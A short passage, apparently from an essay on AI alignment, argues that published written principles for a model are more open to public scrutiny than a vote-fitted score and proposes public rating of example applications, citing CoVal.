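Written principles still have an advantage over a single score fitted to votes on responses, because people can read them, dispute them and point to the one an answer seems to break. For this to be useful, a developer would have to publish how it selected and merged the statements, which principle it follows when two conflict, and examples of how the model applies them. It could then ask the public to judge those examples, much as CoVal's participants rated criteria for particular prompts. Some people would support a principle but reject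 how the model applies it, which would show the developer which part of the process to change.
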